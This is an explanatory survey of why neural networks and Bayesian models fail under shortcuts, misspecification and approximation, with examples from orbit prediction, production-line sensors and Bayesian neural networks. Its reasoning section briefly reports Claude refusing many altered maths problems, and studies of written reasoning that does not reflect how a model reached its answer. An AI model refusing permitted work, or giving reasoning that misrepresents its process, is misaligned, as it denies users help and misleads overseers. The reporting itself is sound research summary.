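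In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. In one study, researchers gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, so a network that tracks the board should give the same label to all sequences that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on 20 million games predicted a legal move 99.9% of the time. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained transformer. The trained one was especially likely to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, which makes sense because it can predict a legal move without telling them apart.

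A network can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful about the board. After training to identify which player had more pieces, the transformer that had first trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that had not.

Three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did poorly on a small version of the gravity test. Each model received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of those points, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt did not label the numbers as forces. Under Newton's law, the force on the planet multiplied by the square of its distance from its star is constant, so a model that recognised the law could have calculated every missing value from one known value. The models had certainly encountered the law in training, so they must have failed to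 recognise that it applied.

### Can the same kind of network learn Newton's law?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the transformer failed to learn gravity because its designers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, like a word. The network therefore started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, the best linear function of its representations of these symbols accounted for only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. The force of gravity depends on distance, which the network could not calculate reliably from such distorted representations.

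Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planets fell into the sun or left the solar system. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to cope with imperfect inputs. With this change, the networks predicted orbits better than those that used bins.

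A network that predicted a planet's motion from its last 100 positions did not represent forces precisely. A linear probe, of the kind used to look for beliefs inside language models, recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. It recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit better, with an R² of about 0.998. The network was apparently doing what Kepler did, fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing the curve. When the network could see only the last two positions, the probe recovered the force better than the ellipse, with R² values of about 0.999 and 0.9.

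The reason is that, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's last step in a straight line, and the third adds the effect of gravity. A network given two positions lacks only the acceleration, so it can improve its predictions only by learning how gravity depends on position. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them.

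The same kind of network learned something much closer to Newton's law after a few changes, which is good evidence against blaming learning itself. But people chose those changes, and they shortened the window because they knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. Built-in assumptions helped here because they suited the problem, just as they helped take-the-best when data were scarce. The network with the long window predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by their accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore have meant picking the one that hadn't learned the force.

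The choice between a short and a long window would matter if, say, an asteroid knocked a planet into a new orbit. Once the planet's position had been recorded twice after the collision, the short-window network would have all the information it needs, while the long-window network would be fitting one ellipse to points from two different orbits.

The reply does not refute all of the original result. A probe shows that someone can read the force from the network's activity, but not that the network would use the force on a new task, which the earlier experiments tested. Every orbit in the reply's data also had the same central mass, so the network never had to learn how gravity depends on mass.

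### No warning at the boundary

In all these cases, the system did well on its original task and then failed without any clear sign that the task or the data had changed. The orbital network gave a force for every planet it was asked about, just as it had given positions. The sensor network on the production line kept outputting 0.15 after the bad batch arrived. A good average score can also hide a shortcut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions where option C was the right answer 75% of the time. Compared with training on balanced data, this lowered the model's accuracy on other questions only slightly, but the share of its wrong answers that were option C rose from roughly 30% to about 70%.

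The errors are also hard to predict from one task to the next. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes language models that learned to use tools by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. During training, the factual questions, where a web search helps, included an irrelevant label that looked like a web index entry. When the same label appeared in maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. In a reverse experiment, which added code-related labels to maths problems in training, the models hardly learned the shortcut, and unnecessary use of code on factual questions rose by at most 3.8 points. The labels were equally unbalanced in both experiments, so nobody could have predicted the difference from that imbalance alone. One possible reason is that the models improved steadily on factual questions during training but very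 little on maths, which left less learning for the code labels to influence.

Researchers can sometimes detect that a model relies on familiar material without knowing what heuristic it uses. *MemoReason* (2026) compared models' answers about factual documents with their answers about fictitious documents that had the same structure and required the same reasoning. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the fictitious documents. The models rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, and the cause of the drop is still unknown.

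### Do scale and written reasoning help?

The strongest models are much less sensitive to superficial changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Of the eight models tested, the frontier models mostly handled these changes, although Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some alterations, so written reasoning alone was not enough to make models robust. But the benchmark can't isolate the effect of scale, because frontier models also differ from the others in their training.

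A model that does worse on altered problems may have changed its approach rather than repeated an old rule. According to *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 94% of simple variants of a set of problems and 84% of hard ones. Its written solutions to the hard variants used noticeably different heuristics from the start.

Written reasoning can help by dividing a problem into manageable steps, but the model still has to choose the first one. *First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo et al., 2024) added irrelevant sentences to school maths problems. If the question was about Judy, for example, the extra sentence might say how many apples Judy's mother had. Google's PaLM 2 used such a sentence in 57.9% of its solutions, compared with 18.4% for irrelevant sentences without the matching name. For GPT-4, the figures were 35.5% and 21.1%. In a separate experiment with longer problems, models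 used distractors less often as they approached the answer. These models are old, but the result suggests why a model might begin with a guess even if its later steps are sound.

A model can also write out steps that it doesn't need. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on artificial arithmetic problems and found that they skipped steps more often when an easy cue to the answer was available. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often removing a written step changed a model's answer. On problems with conflicting cues, such as a review that praises a film's story and criticises its acting, removing a step changed the answer 28% to 35% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5, the figure was at least 66% on every task. A low figure is a reason to be careful about treating the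 written steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it doesn't prove that the model didn't use the written reasoning, since it may be able to recover a missing step from the others.

Longer reasoning can make a model's answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The researchers had to design these tasks specially, and models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks however long they reasoned, so the results don't show that longer reasoning usually does harm.

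### Training against a known shortcut

If engineers know which shortcut a network uses, they can sometimes remove it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a method that penalises a network during training for relying on a chosen concept, such as an image's background. On the Waterbirds dataset, this corrected the shortcut even when the background predicted every training label. The network could still detect the background but no longer relied on it to classify the bird. The penalty supplied information missing from the loss, which did not specify that people wanted the network to use the bird.

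Penalising a shortcut during training can fail if the network moves the concept to a different part of its internal representation, for example, or encodes it in a form that a linear measure misses. Someone also has to identify the shortcut before it can be penalised. An AI agent did this for chest X-rays, which makes the method more practical for large systems. But the method offers no obvious way to correct the failures in *MemoReason*, because nobody yet knows which feature to penalise.

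## How does explicit inference fail?

A system can calculate exactly from its stated hypotheses and still give badly wrong probabilities, because the rules of probability only guarantee that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. In the drifting sensor example, the explicit model kept using a false-alarm rate that was no longer true. A model can also make false assumptions about how pieces of evidence are related, which hypotheses are possible, or how noisy the data are. Unlimited computing power would not remove the resulting errors, and more data can make the system more confident in them.

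### Counting the same evidence twice

On the original production line, a defective part is 18 times as likely to be flagged as a good one (0.90/0.05), so each independent flag multiplies the odds of a defect by 18. Suppose a flagged part's second reading comes from a display that repeats the first. The second reading adds no information, so the probability of a defect should stay at 0.154, its value after one flag. A model that treats the readings as independent gives 0.766, and 0.983 if a third reading also repeats the first.

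The likelihood is wrong because the model multiplies 0.90 by 0.90 and 0.05 by 0.05, when the second factor should be 1 in both cases. The same error occurs if a system counts three newspaper articles as independent sources when all three reprint one agency report.

Partial copying is harder to handle because the right discount depends on the readings themselves. If the display repeats the first reading half the time, at random, and otherwise shows a fresh one, the right probability after two flags is 0.248. But if the first reading is a flag and the second is a pass, the second must be fresh, so the model should give it full weight.

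### Hypotheses with no probability

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the evidence. Leaving sensor drift out of a model has the same effect as giving it a prior of zero, which few people would do deliberately.

Even a small prior probability of drift would let the model recover. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the sensor has drifted and now flags 20% of good parts, and the rest to the hypothesis that the sensor works as before. An inspector opens 230 flagged parts and finds ten defective. The expected number is about 35 if the sensor works as before and about ten if it has drifted, so the posterior probability of drift rises above 0.999. If the prior were zero, the posterior would stay at zero no matter how many parts the inspector opened.

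### Certainty about the wrong hypothesis

If every hypothesis is false, the posterior usually converges on the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two hypotheses A and B with equal priors, after n independent observations,

log odds of A over B ≈ n × [KL(truth ‖ B) − KL(truth ‖ A)]

The formula depends only on which hypothesis is closer to the truth. Even if both are far from it, the odds in favour of the closer one grow exponentially with n.

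Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example of a system with two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 60%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 80% are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. The system then gives the next toss an almost exactly 80% chance of heads, even though only 60 of the 100 tosses landed heads.

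If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but the posterior usually favours one of them strongly. In 37% of runs of 100 tosses, a fair coin lands on the same side at least 55 times, which gives one hypothesis odds of at least a million to one.

The production-line model that estimated the defect rate from the share of parts flagged has the same problem after the sensor drifts. The true rate is 1%, but with 10,000 parts, the model's 95% *credible interval* (the range that contains 95% of the posterior probability) runs from roughly 17.5% to 19.4%. With a million parts, it narrows to between 18.4% and 18.6%. More data generally doesn't correct the error from a false likelihood. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

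The intervals can be too narrow even when they are centred on the right value. Suppose a model estimates an average from measurements, assuming their standard deviation is 1 when it is really 2. With little prior information, its 95% intervals will contain the true average only about 67% of the time, at any sample size. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, note that the true coverage can be arbitrarily far below the stated level. Forecast intervals can also be too narrow. In a nuclear-physics example from *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), an interval that should have contained 68% of the observations contained only half.

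### When easy data points do the damage

In the coin example, no hypothesis was close to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian inference can also go badly wrong when one of the hypotheses makes the best possible predictions.

The main experiment used linear regression with up to 50 input variables, of which only the first four affected the output. The system had to infer how many variables to include and what weight to give each one. Like most textbook regressions, it assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. In the actual data, each point had a 50% chance of having ordinary inputs and a noisy output. Otherwise, its inputs and output were all exactly zero, which placed it on the correct regression line.

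Although these points lie exactly on the right line, the posterior moved towards models with far too many variables. Up to a sample size of 100, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model available. It was also overconfident about its accuracy. The same method did very well when the noise really was constant.

This probably happens because a blend of complicated models can imitate noise that varies with the input. At an input of zero, the weights have no effect, so all the models agree. Away from zero, they disagree, and their average forecast spreads out. The blend therefore assigns high probabilities to data with no noise at zero and plenty elsewhere, even though its individual models are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen confirm that the blended forecast did well on the logarithmic score, which rewards high probabilities for what happens, but badly on squared error.

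Standard Bayesian inference eventually recovered in the experiments with 50 variables, but took much longer with 100. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with an unlimited number of variables. The title of their paper describes the failure as inconsistency, which means that the method would never reach the best answer however much data it had. The experiments do not quite show this, but Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that it can happen in a more artificial problem.

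Grünwald and van Ommen also describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. Several standard non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model had severe problems with the same data.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to give the data less weight by raising the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

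With η = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0, the system learns nothing. Statisticians call η the *learning rate* and the likelihood *tempered*.

Raising the likelihood to the power of one half exactly undoes the double counting on the production line. The model's likelihood for two flags is 0.90² if the part is defective and 0.05² if it is good. The square roots are 0.90 and 0.05, which are the likelihoods for a single flag, so the posterior is 0.154 again. But the same power would also halve the weight of independent evidence, such as an X-ray of the part. If the display copies half the time, no single power is right for both two flags and a flag followed by a pass, because the first needs a power of about 0.60 and the second needs a power of 1.

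In practice, the power has to be chosen using the data. Grünwald and van Ommen do this with an algorithm called *SafeBayes*, which tries a list of powers, ranging from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each power, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the points so far, and measures the loss of its prediction for the next point. It then picks the power with the lowest total loss.

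SafeBayes averages the losses of the separate hypotheses, whereas the usual Bayesian score is the loss of their blended forecast. For example, if two hypotheses each have a posterior probability of one half and give the next outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the blended forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of 1 bit. The separate losses are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, so SafeBayes gets 1.74. A posterior that blends poor hypotheses into a good forecast therefore doesn't get a good score from SafeBayes. Such blending was the trouble in the regression experiment, where the power stayed too close to 1 to help when Grünwald and van Ommen chose it by the usual Bayesian score.

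With SafeBayes, the regression found the right number of variables and predicted well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference in the main experiment.

### What remains disputed about the power

Researchers disagree about what the power should achieve, and they have proposed many other rules for choosing it. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three alternatives. One resamples the data many times and adjusts the power until 95% credible regions contain the original estimate 95% of the time. This rule was designed to produce regions with the stated coverage, and it did so most reliably. SafeBayes regions contained the right value less often as the misspecification grew worse. All four rules failed in a medical example with a badly wrong logistic regression.

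The rules also differ in how they behave as data accumulate. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression that omitted an important variable. With SafeBayes, the power settled at a roughly constant value, while with a Bayesian form of cross-validation it shrank towards zero. Some rules have a fixed chance of producing an infinite power, in which case the prior has no effect and all the probability goes to the single best-fitting hypothesis. New rules are still appearing, such as the one in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026).

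A more basic objection is that tempering often makes no difference to predictions. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, proved that once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate, every power within a fixed range gives nearly the same forecasts. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a power of one half reduces the odds after 100 tosses from a trillion to one to a million to one, but the forecast is still 80% heads.

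This is compatible with the regression results, because the posterior had not concentrated there. Tempering can improve predictions in that situation and in small samples, and it affects the width of credible intervals at any sample size. But it can't produce a good forecast from a posterior that has already concentrated on a bad hypothesis.

### Bayesian networks on corrupted images

A posterior can also fail by keeping too much uncertainty. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied this in Bayesian neural networks, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very computationally intensive sampling method, to get close to the exact posterior. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate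 and the conventional network was 69% accurate.

Izmailov and colleagues explain this using pictures of handwritten digits, in which the pixels near the edges are always black and so have a value of zero. A network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so if a pixel is zero in every training image, its weight never affects a prediction on those images, and the likelihood doesn't depend on it. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as its prior. Conventional training usually penalizes large weights, which pushes a weight with no other effect towards zero.

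This makes no difference until the edge pixels change. Suppose noise gives 100 of them a value of 0.5, and the prior standard deviation of their weights is 0.1. In each sampled network, these pixels then add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a neuron's input. In a linear model, the random amounts would cancel out in the average prediction, but in a neural network they generally don't. The same pixels have little effect on the conventional network.

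The same problem arises whenever some weighted combination of the inputs stays constant across the training data, even if each input varies. The Bayesian networks performed much better on rotated or shifted images, which tend to preserve such patterns, than on noisy images, which tend to break them.

In this case, the network has weight settings that work well on the corrupted images, since conventional training finds one. The posterior also correctly reflects the lack of information about the edge weights in the training data. The poor assumption is in the prior, which treats an edge pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle. Izmailov and colleagues therefore proposed a prior that keeps weights small along directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption, but the Bayesian network still did worse than conventional training on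 images with altered contrast.

Later work has confirmed the problem. In *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024), Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was generally the worst method on corrupted images, and a new sampler that closely matched Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's predictions also got worse as the corruption increased. Averaging several conventionally trained networks worked better. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) lets the prior depend on the new input, so uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. It reports better accuracy and calibration than existing methods under this kind of shift.

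### Checks and richer models

Bayesian statisticians have long known that their models are false, and they have several ways to deal with this. One is a *predictive check*, which simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. The production-line model with a fixed defect rate of 1% predicts about 59 flags per 1,000 parts. After the sensor drifts, the real data contain about 207, so the model fails the check immediately.

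But the model that estimates the defect rate passes the same check. It fits its estimate to the share of parts flagged, so its simulated data match the real data almost perfectly. The check would have to use other data, such as the results of opening flagged parts. The model predicts that about 185 of 230 flagged parts are defective, and the inspector finds ten. Similarly, a copied second reading produces the normal number of flags, and only a check on how often the two readings agree would reveal the copying.

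A predictive check can even be uninformative by construction. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) analysed a proposal to choose the power with such a check. In ordinary linear regression with standard uninformative priors, the check's result is the same for every power if the size of the noise is known. If it is unknown, the result doesn't depend on the data. The procedure then typically picks the lowest power on the list. In Le's simulations, this made 90% forecast intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a power chosen on held-out data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) develops this held-out approach. However, held-out data from before the drift would not show how the sensor behaves afterwards.

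Another reply is to add the missing hypotheses. Suppose the model gives a 1% prior to the possibility that the second reading copies the first. Independent readings would agree on about 90% of parts, so 100 agreements in a row multiply the odds of copying by about 24,000. This raises the probability of copying from 1% to over 99%, and the model stops double-counting without manual correction.

Adding hypotheses is the best remedy when someone can say what might be wrong, but adding them at random isn't enough. In the regression experiment, going from 50 variables to 100 made matters worse, because the new hypotheses were about additional variables when the model was wrong about the noise. A larger set can also include simple hypotheses that fit the data but mislead. Jewson adds that richer models can be harder to interpret and compute, and that even very complex ones may be misspecified.

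### Changing what the posterior is for

A third reply is that Bayesian inference never needed a true model. Jewson reviews a result that defines the posterior without assuming one. Of all the distributions q over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

E_q[−log P(D | H)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average loss of the hypotheses on the data, and the second is the distance from the prior. The posterior is thus a compromise between fitting the data and keeping to earlier beliefs, which makes sense even if every hypothesis is false.

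Another suggested remedy is to change the loss. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single observation to which a hypothesis assigns almost zero probability can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine rods measure 10.4 mm and someone records a tenth as 104 mm. A model with bell-shaped noise and a weak prior will estimate the average length at about 19.8 mm. *Generalised Bayesian inference* allows other losses, including ones that limit the influence of any one observation. Such a loss would keep the estimate near 10.4 mm. In Wu and Martin's medical example, replacing the logistic regression with a loss defined directly on the quantity of interest gave intervals with the right coverage, as long as the resampling rule set the power. But a loss has no natural scale, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give the data.

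*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) changes the first term in another way. It scores the blended forecast of all the hypotheses, whereas the ordinary posterior averages their separate losses. The resulting posterior still concentrates on the truth if the model is correct, but otherwise it stays spread out however much data there are. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, it would settle on a weight of two thirds for the 80% hypothesis and one third for the 20% hypothesis, which gives a forecast of exactly 60%. In the nuclear-physics example, this kind of posterior gave much more realistic uncertainty than either the ordinary posterior or one with a more robust loss. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) extends the approach to tracking hidden quantities that change over time.

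These weights describe the mixture that predicts best, not the probability that each hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that the coin lands heads 80% of the time gets a weight of two thirds even though it is false. Updating is also harder, because the old posterior and a new observation are not enough to calculate the new posterior. SafeBayes is designed not to reward such mixtures, so the two repairs suit different purposes: a good mixture is useful for forecasting the next toss, but understanding how the coin behaves requires a single hypothesis that is close to the truth.

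### An assumption that someone can read

Like a shortcut, a false assumption can go unnoticed until conditions change. A network that classifies birds by their background does well as long as waterbirds appear on water, and a model that treats two readings as independent does well as long as they are. To find the shortcut, researchers have to experiment on the network or examine its internal activity, whereas the independence assumption is stated in the model. An engineer who doubts it can compare the two readings on a few hundred parts and then change it.

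Someone still has to doubt an explicit assumption before correcting it. Every description of Grünwald and van Ommen's regression includes the assumption of constant noise, but points lying exactly on the correct regression line would give few people a reason to question it. Missing hypotheses are harder to notice because they aren't written down. The prior that damaged the image networks was fully explicit, a bell curve for each weight, but its implications for a noisy picture became clear only after an analysis of how those weights interact with unchanging pixels.

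## What does explicit inference cost, and what do its approximations lose?

Even if every stated assumption is true, a computer still has to do the calculation. The production-line example had two hypotheses and one sensor, so a few multiplications were enough. Suppose instead that engineers want to track 30 machines, each either in or out of adjustment. A full table of the joint probabilities needs an entry for every combination, or 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion). Ten more machines would bring the total to about 1.1 trillion. To find the probability that machine 30 is out of adjustment, a program working from the table would have to add up half the entries.

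A Bayesian network can avoid the table when each variable depends directly on only a few others. If the machines stand in a row and the state of each depends only on the one before it, the network needs only 59 numbers, one for the first machine and two for each of the other 29. A program can then work along the row and compute the probability for machine 30 with 58 multiplications.

### Which problems are hard?

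*Treewidth* measures how far a network is from such a simple structure. It is 1 for a row or any branching tree, and 30 for a 30-by-30 grid in which each machine affects its neighbours. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) explains that inference on a tree takes time proportional to the number of variables, while the standard exact method for other networks takes time that grows exponentially with treewidth. On the grid, that method would need tables with about two billion entries. The paper also proves, under two assumptions that most specialists accepted, that no other restriction on a network's structure is enough to make inference easy. Many real networks have low treewidth, so *Exact and approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends estimating it before giving up on an exact answer.

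Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in general Bayesian networks is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method, and most experts believe that none exists. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. For example, a puzzle might have 30 switches and a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on or switch 8 is off". The network makes each switch on or off with probability one half and includes a variable that is true when the switches satisfy every rule. The probability that this variable is true is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could always compute such probabilities quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

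Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is NP-hard. We can see why by adding an alarm that always sounds if the switches satisfy the rules, and otherwise sounds with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. Given that the alarm has sounded, the probability that the switches satisfy the rules is at least 0.999 if the puzzle has a solution, and zero if it doesn't. Even an estimate that was wrong by 0.4 would therefore reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. Huggins adds that, under standard assumptions, algorithms that use random numbers do not avoid this difficulty.

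The problem gets easier without the strict rules and the one tiny probability that the puzzle depends on. Dagum and Luby (1997) proved in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that a form of random sampling gives fast approximations in networks with no extreme conditional probabilities. According to Huggins, the difficulty comes from how much a variable's probabilities can change with the variables it depends on. A defect raises the chance of a flag from 0.05 to 0.90, a factor of 18, which is harmless. A rule that parts from machine 2 never carry a green label makes the factor infinite.

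These worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast and accurate on every network, but they don't show that any particular problem is hard.

### Four substitutes for the posterior

A neural network has too many possible weight settings to list in a table. If each of 1,000 weights could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, and P(D) in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them. But engineers can easily multiply the prior by the likelihood for any one setting, and they can compare the products for two settings to find how probable one is relative to the other. The common approximations all start from these products.

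Their errors are easiest to see on a posterior with two peaks, or *modes*. Suppose the share of parts flagged on the production line jumps to about 21%. A flagged part has a 0.82 probability of being defective if the cause is bad metal, but only 0.04 if the sensor has drifted. An engineer who gives bad metal a 70% posterior probability and sensor drift 30% should forecast that a flagged part is defective with probability 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.59.

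The *Laplace approximation* uses ordinary training to find the top of one peak, measures how sharply the posterior curves there, and fits a bell curve with the same curvature. Here it would give about 0.82 or about 0.04, depending on where training ended up, and would not reveal the other value. The bell curve can also fit its own peak poorly. Suppose an inspector starts with a prior that makes every defect rate equally probable, then finds one defective part in 20. The posterior peaks at 0.05 but has a long tail towards higher rates, so the next part has a 0.091 chance of being defective. The Laplace approximation is centred on 0.05 and gives a 15% probability to defect rates below zero.

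*Variational inference* approximates the posterior by searching a chosen family of simple distributions for the member with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. The usual form of this divergence heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, such as in the gap between two peaks. A single bell curve therefore tends to cover one peak and miss the other. More flexible families do better, but Fisher and Marzouk (2025) note in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* that variational methods typically capture a few peaks at most.

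The most common family, called *mean-field*, also treats the weights as independent. If two weights can compensate for each other, with a correlation of −0.95, the best mean-field fit gives each a standard deviation only 31% as large as the true one. Mean-field also needs a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, or two million numbers for a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) instead build each grid by multiplying two much narrower ones, which makes the weights vary together. If the narrow grids are 15 columns wide, this takes 60,000 numbers. Their method was substantially better than mean-field at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

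*Sampling* makes no assumption about the posterior's shape. A program starts from one setting of the weights and repeatedly moves them a little towards higher posterior probability, adding random noise each time. With the right amount of noise, the time it spends near any setting is, in the long run, proportional to the posterior probability there. The program saves settings along the way and averages their predictions. But reaching the right proportions can take a very long time. A program that starts on the bad-metal peak has to cross a region of very low probability to reach the other peak, and it may not do so in the time available.

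A *deep ensemble* averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies often end up on different peaks, but each is a single point and doesn't represent the spread around its peak. The number of copies that reach a peak depends on how easily training finds it, which may have little to do with the peak's posterior probability. If half the copies ended up on each peak in the example, the ensemble would forecast 0.43 instead of 0.59.

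*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield et al., 2024) compares these last two methods on a posterior with two modes. The ensemble found both modes but showed no uncertainty within them, while a single chain explored within modes but had difficulty moving between them. Running many chains in parallel covered both modes and explored within each. This takes little extra programming, because adding the right noise to an ensemble's training turns each copy into a chain.

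### The case for sampling

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is about to overtake the other methods for Bayesian neural networks. They report that once ordinary training has found a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training did. It used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Their main evidence is a set of comparisons from recent papers. In the table, log loss is cross-entropy on test data, so lower is better.

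| Network | Weights sampled | Compared with | Measure | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | Log loss | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Deep ensemble | Log loss | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Wide vision network | 73 million | One network | Log loss | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | One network | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | 0.80 | 0.95 |
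| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | One network | Loss on English | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The wide vision network comes from *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin and colleagues, 2024). The drop in log loss means the typical probability given to the right label rose from about 0.57 to 0.73. Accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 89.8%, so the network was mostly making the same mistakes with less confidence. The method needed 90 passes through the data, while an earlier study that used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a different network needed 60 million for similar accuracy.

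Much of this saving comes from sampling only part of the posterior. The algorithm of Paulin and colleagues pulls the weights back towards their starting point, so each chain samples the neighbourhood of one peak. The result therefore shows that averaging over one neighbourhood is much better than using a single point in it. It does not show that sampling beats an ensemble, because Paulin and colleagues tested ensembles only on smaller networks, with up to 1.6 million weights. On those networks, sampling around each member gave slightly better accuracy and much better calibration than an ordinary ensemble of the same size. This is fairer evidence for sampling, although the sampled version made at least three times as many passes through the data.

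The Llama 3 experiment by Duffield and colleagues is the most relevant to language models. They used ten parallel chains to sample the weights of the model's last attention layer while training it further on science textbooks. The model then had to supply the last word of 100 scientific statements, first in English and then in Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks. The score of 0.95 is the chance that a randomly chosen Samoan statement gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen English one, so guessing would score 0.5.

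The method depends on separating two reasons for an uncertain forecast. Suppose two chains give a word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each forecast alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The 0.53-bit difference measures how much the chains' forecasts differ, and is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If both chains had given 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit, but the epistemic part would be zero. With ten chains, total uncertainty scored 0.90 at detecting Samoan and the epistemic part scored 0.95. With a single long chain, the epistemic part scored 0.17, much worse than guessing. Duffield and colleagues think that the chain stayed in one mode, so its saved settings were nearly identical and gave similar forecasts even for Samoan.

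The experiment did not include an ordinary ensemble of ten models, so part of the improvement from 0.80 to 0.95 may come from having ten models instead of one. Duffield and colleagues note that with a lot of data the added noise becomes very small, which makes the two methods almost the same. Samoan is also an easy case, because a much simpler program could detect the change of language. Sampling also kept only part of the benefit of further training, reducing the loss on English from 4.68 to 4.40, whereas ordinary training reduced it to 4.20.

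Using the posterior now takes more computation than finding it. Every saved setting must process every new input, and Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network, even when the settings run in parallel. They want researchers to focus on compressing many saved settings into a few. They also accept that nobody can guarantee a chain has run long enough on a large network, so sampling remains an approximation in practice.

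### The record of ensembles

In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rank deep ensembles as the gold standard, ahead of the approximate Bayesian methods they survey. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks beat a single network and two substitutes that need fewer computing resources on accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images. One of the substitutes was Monte Carlo dropout, a popular approximation to Bayesian inference that randomly switches off parts of a network at each prediction.

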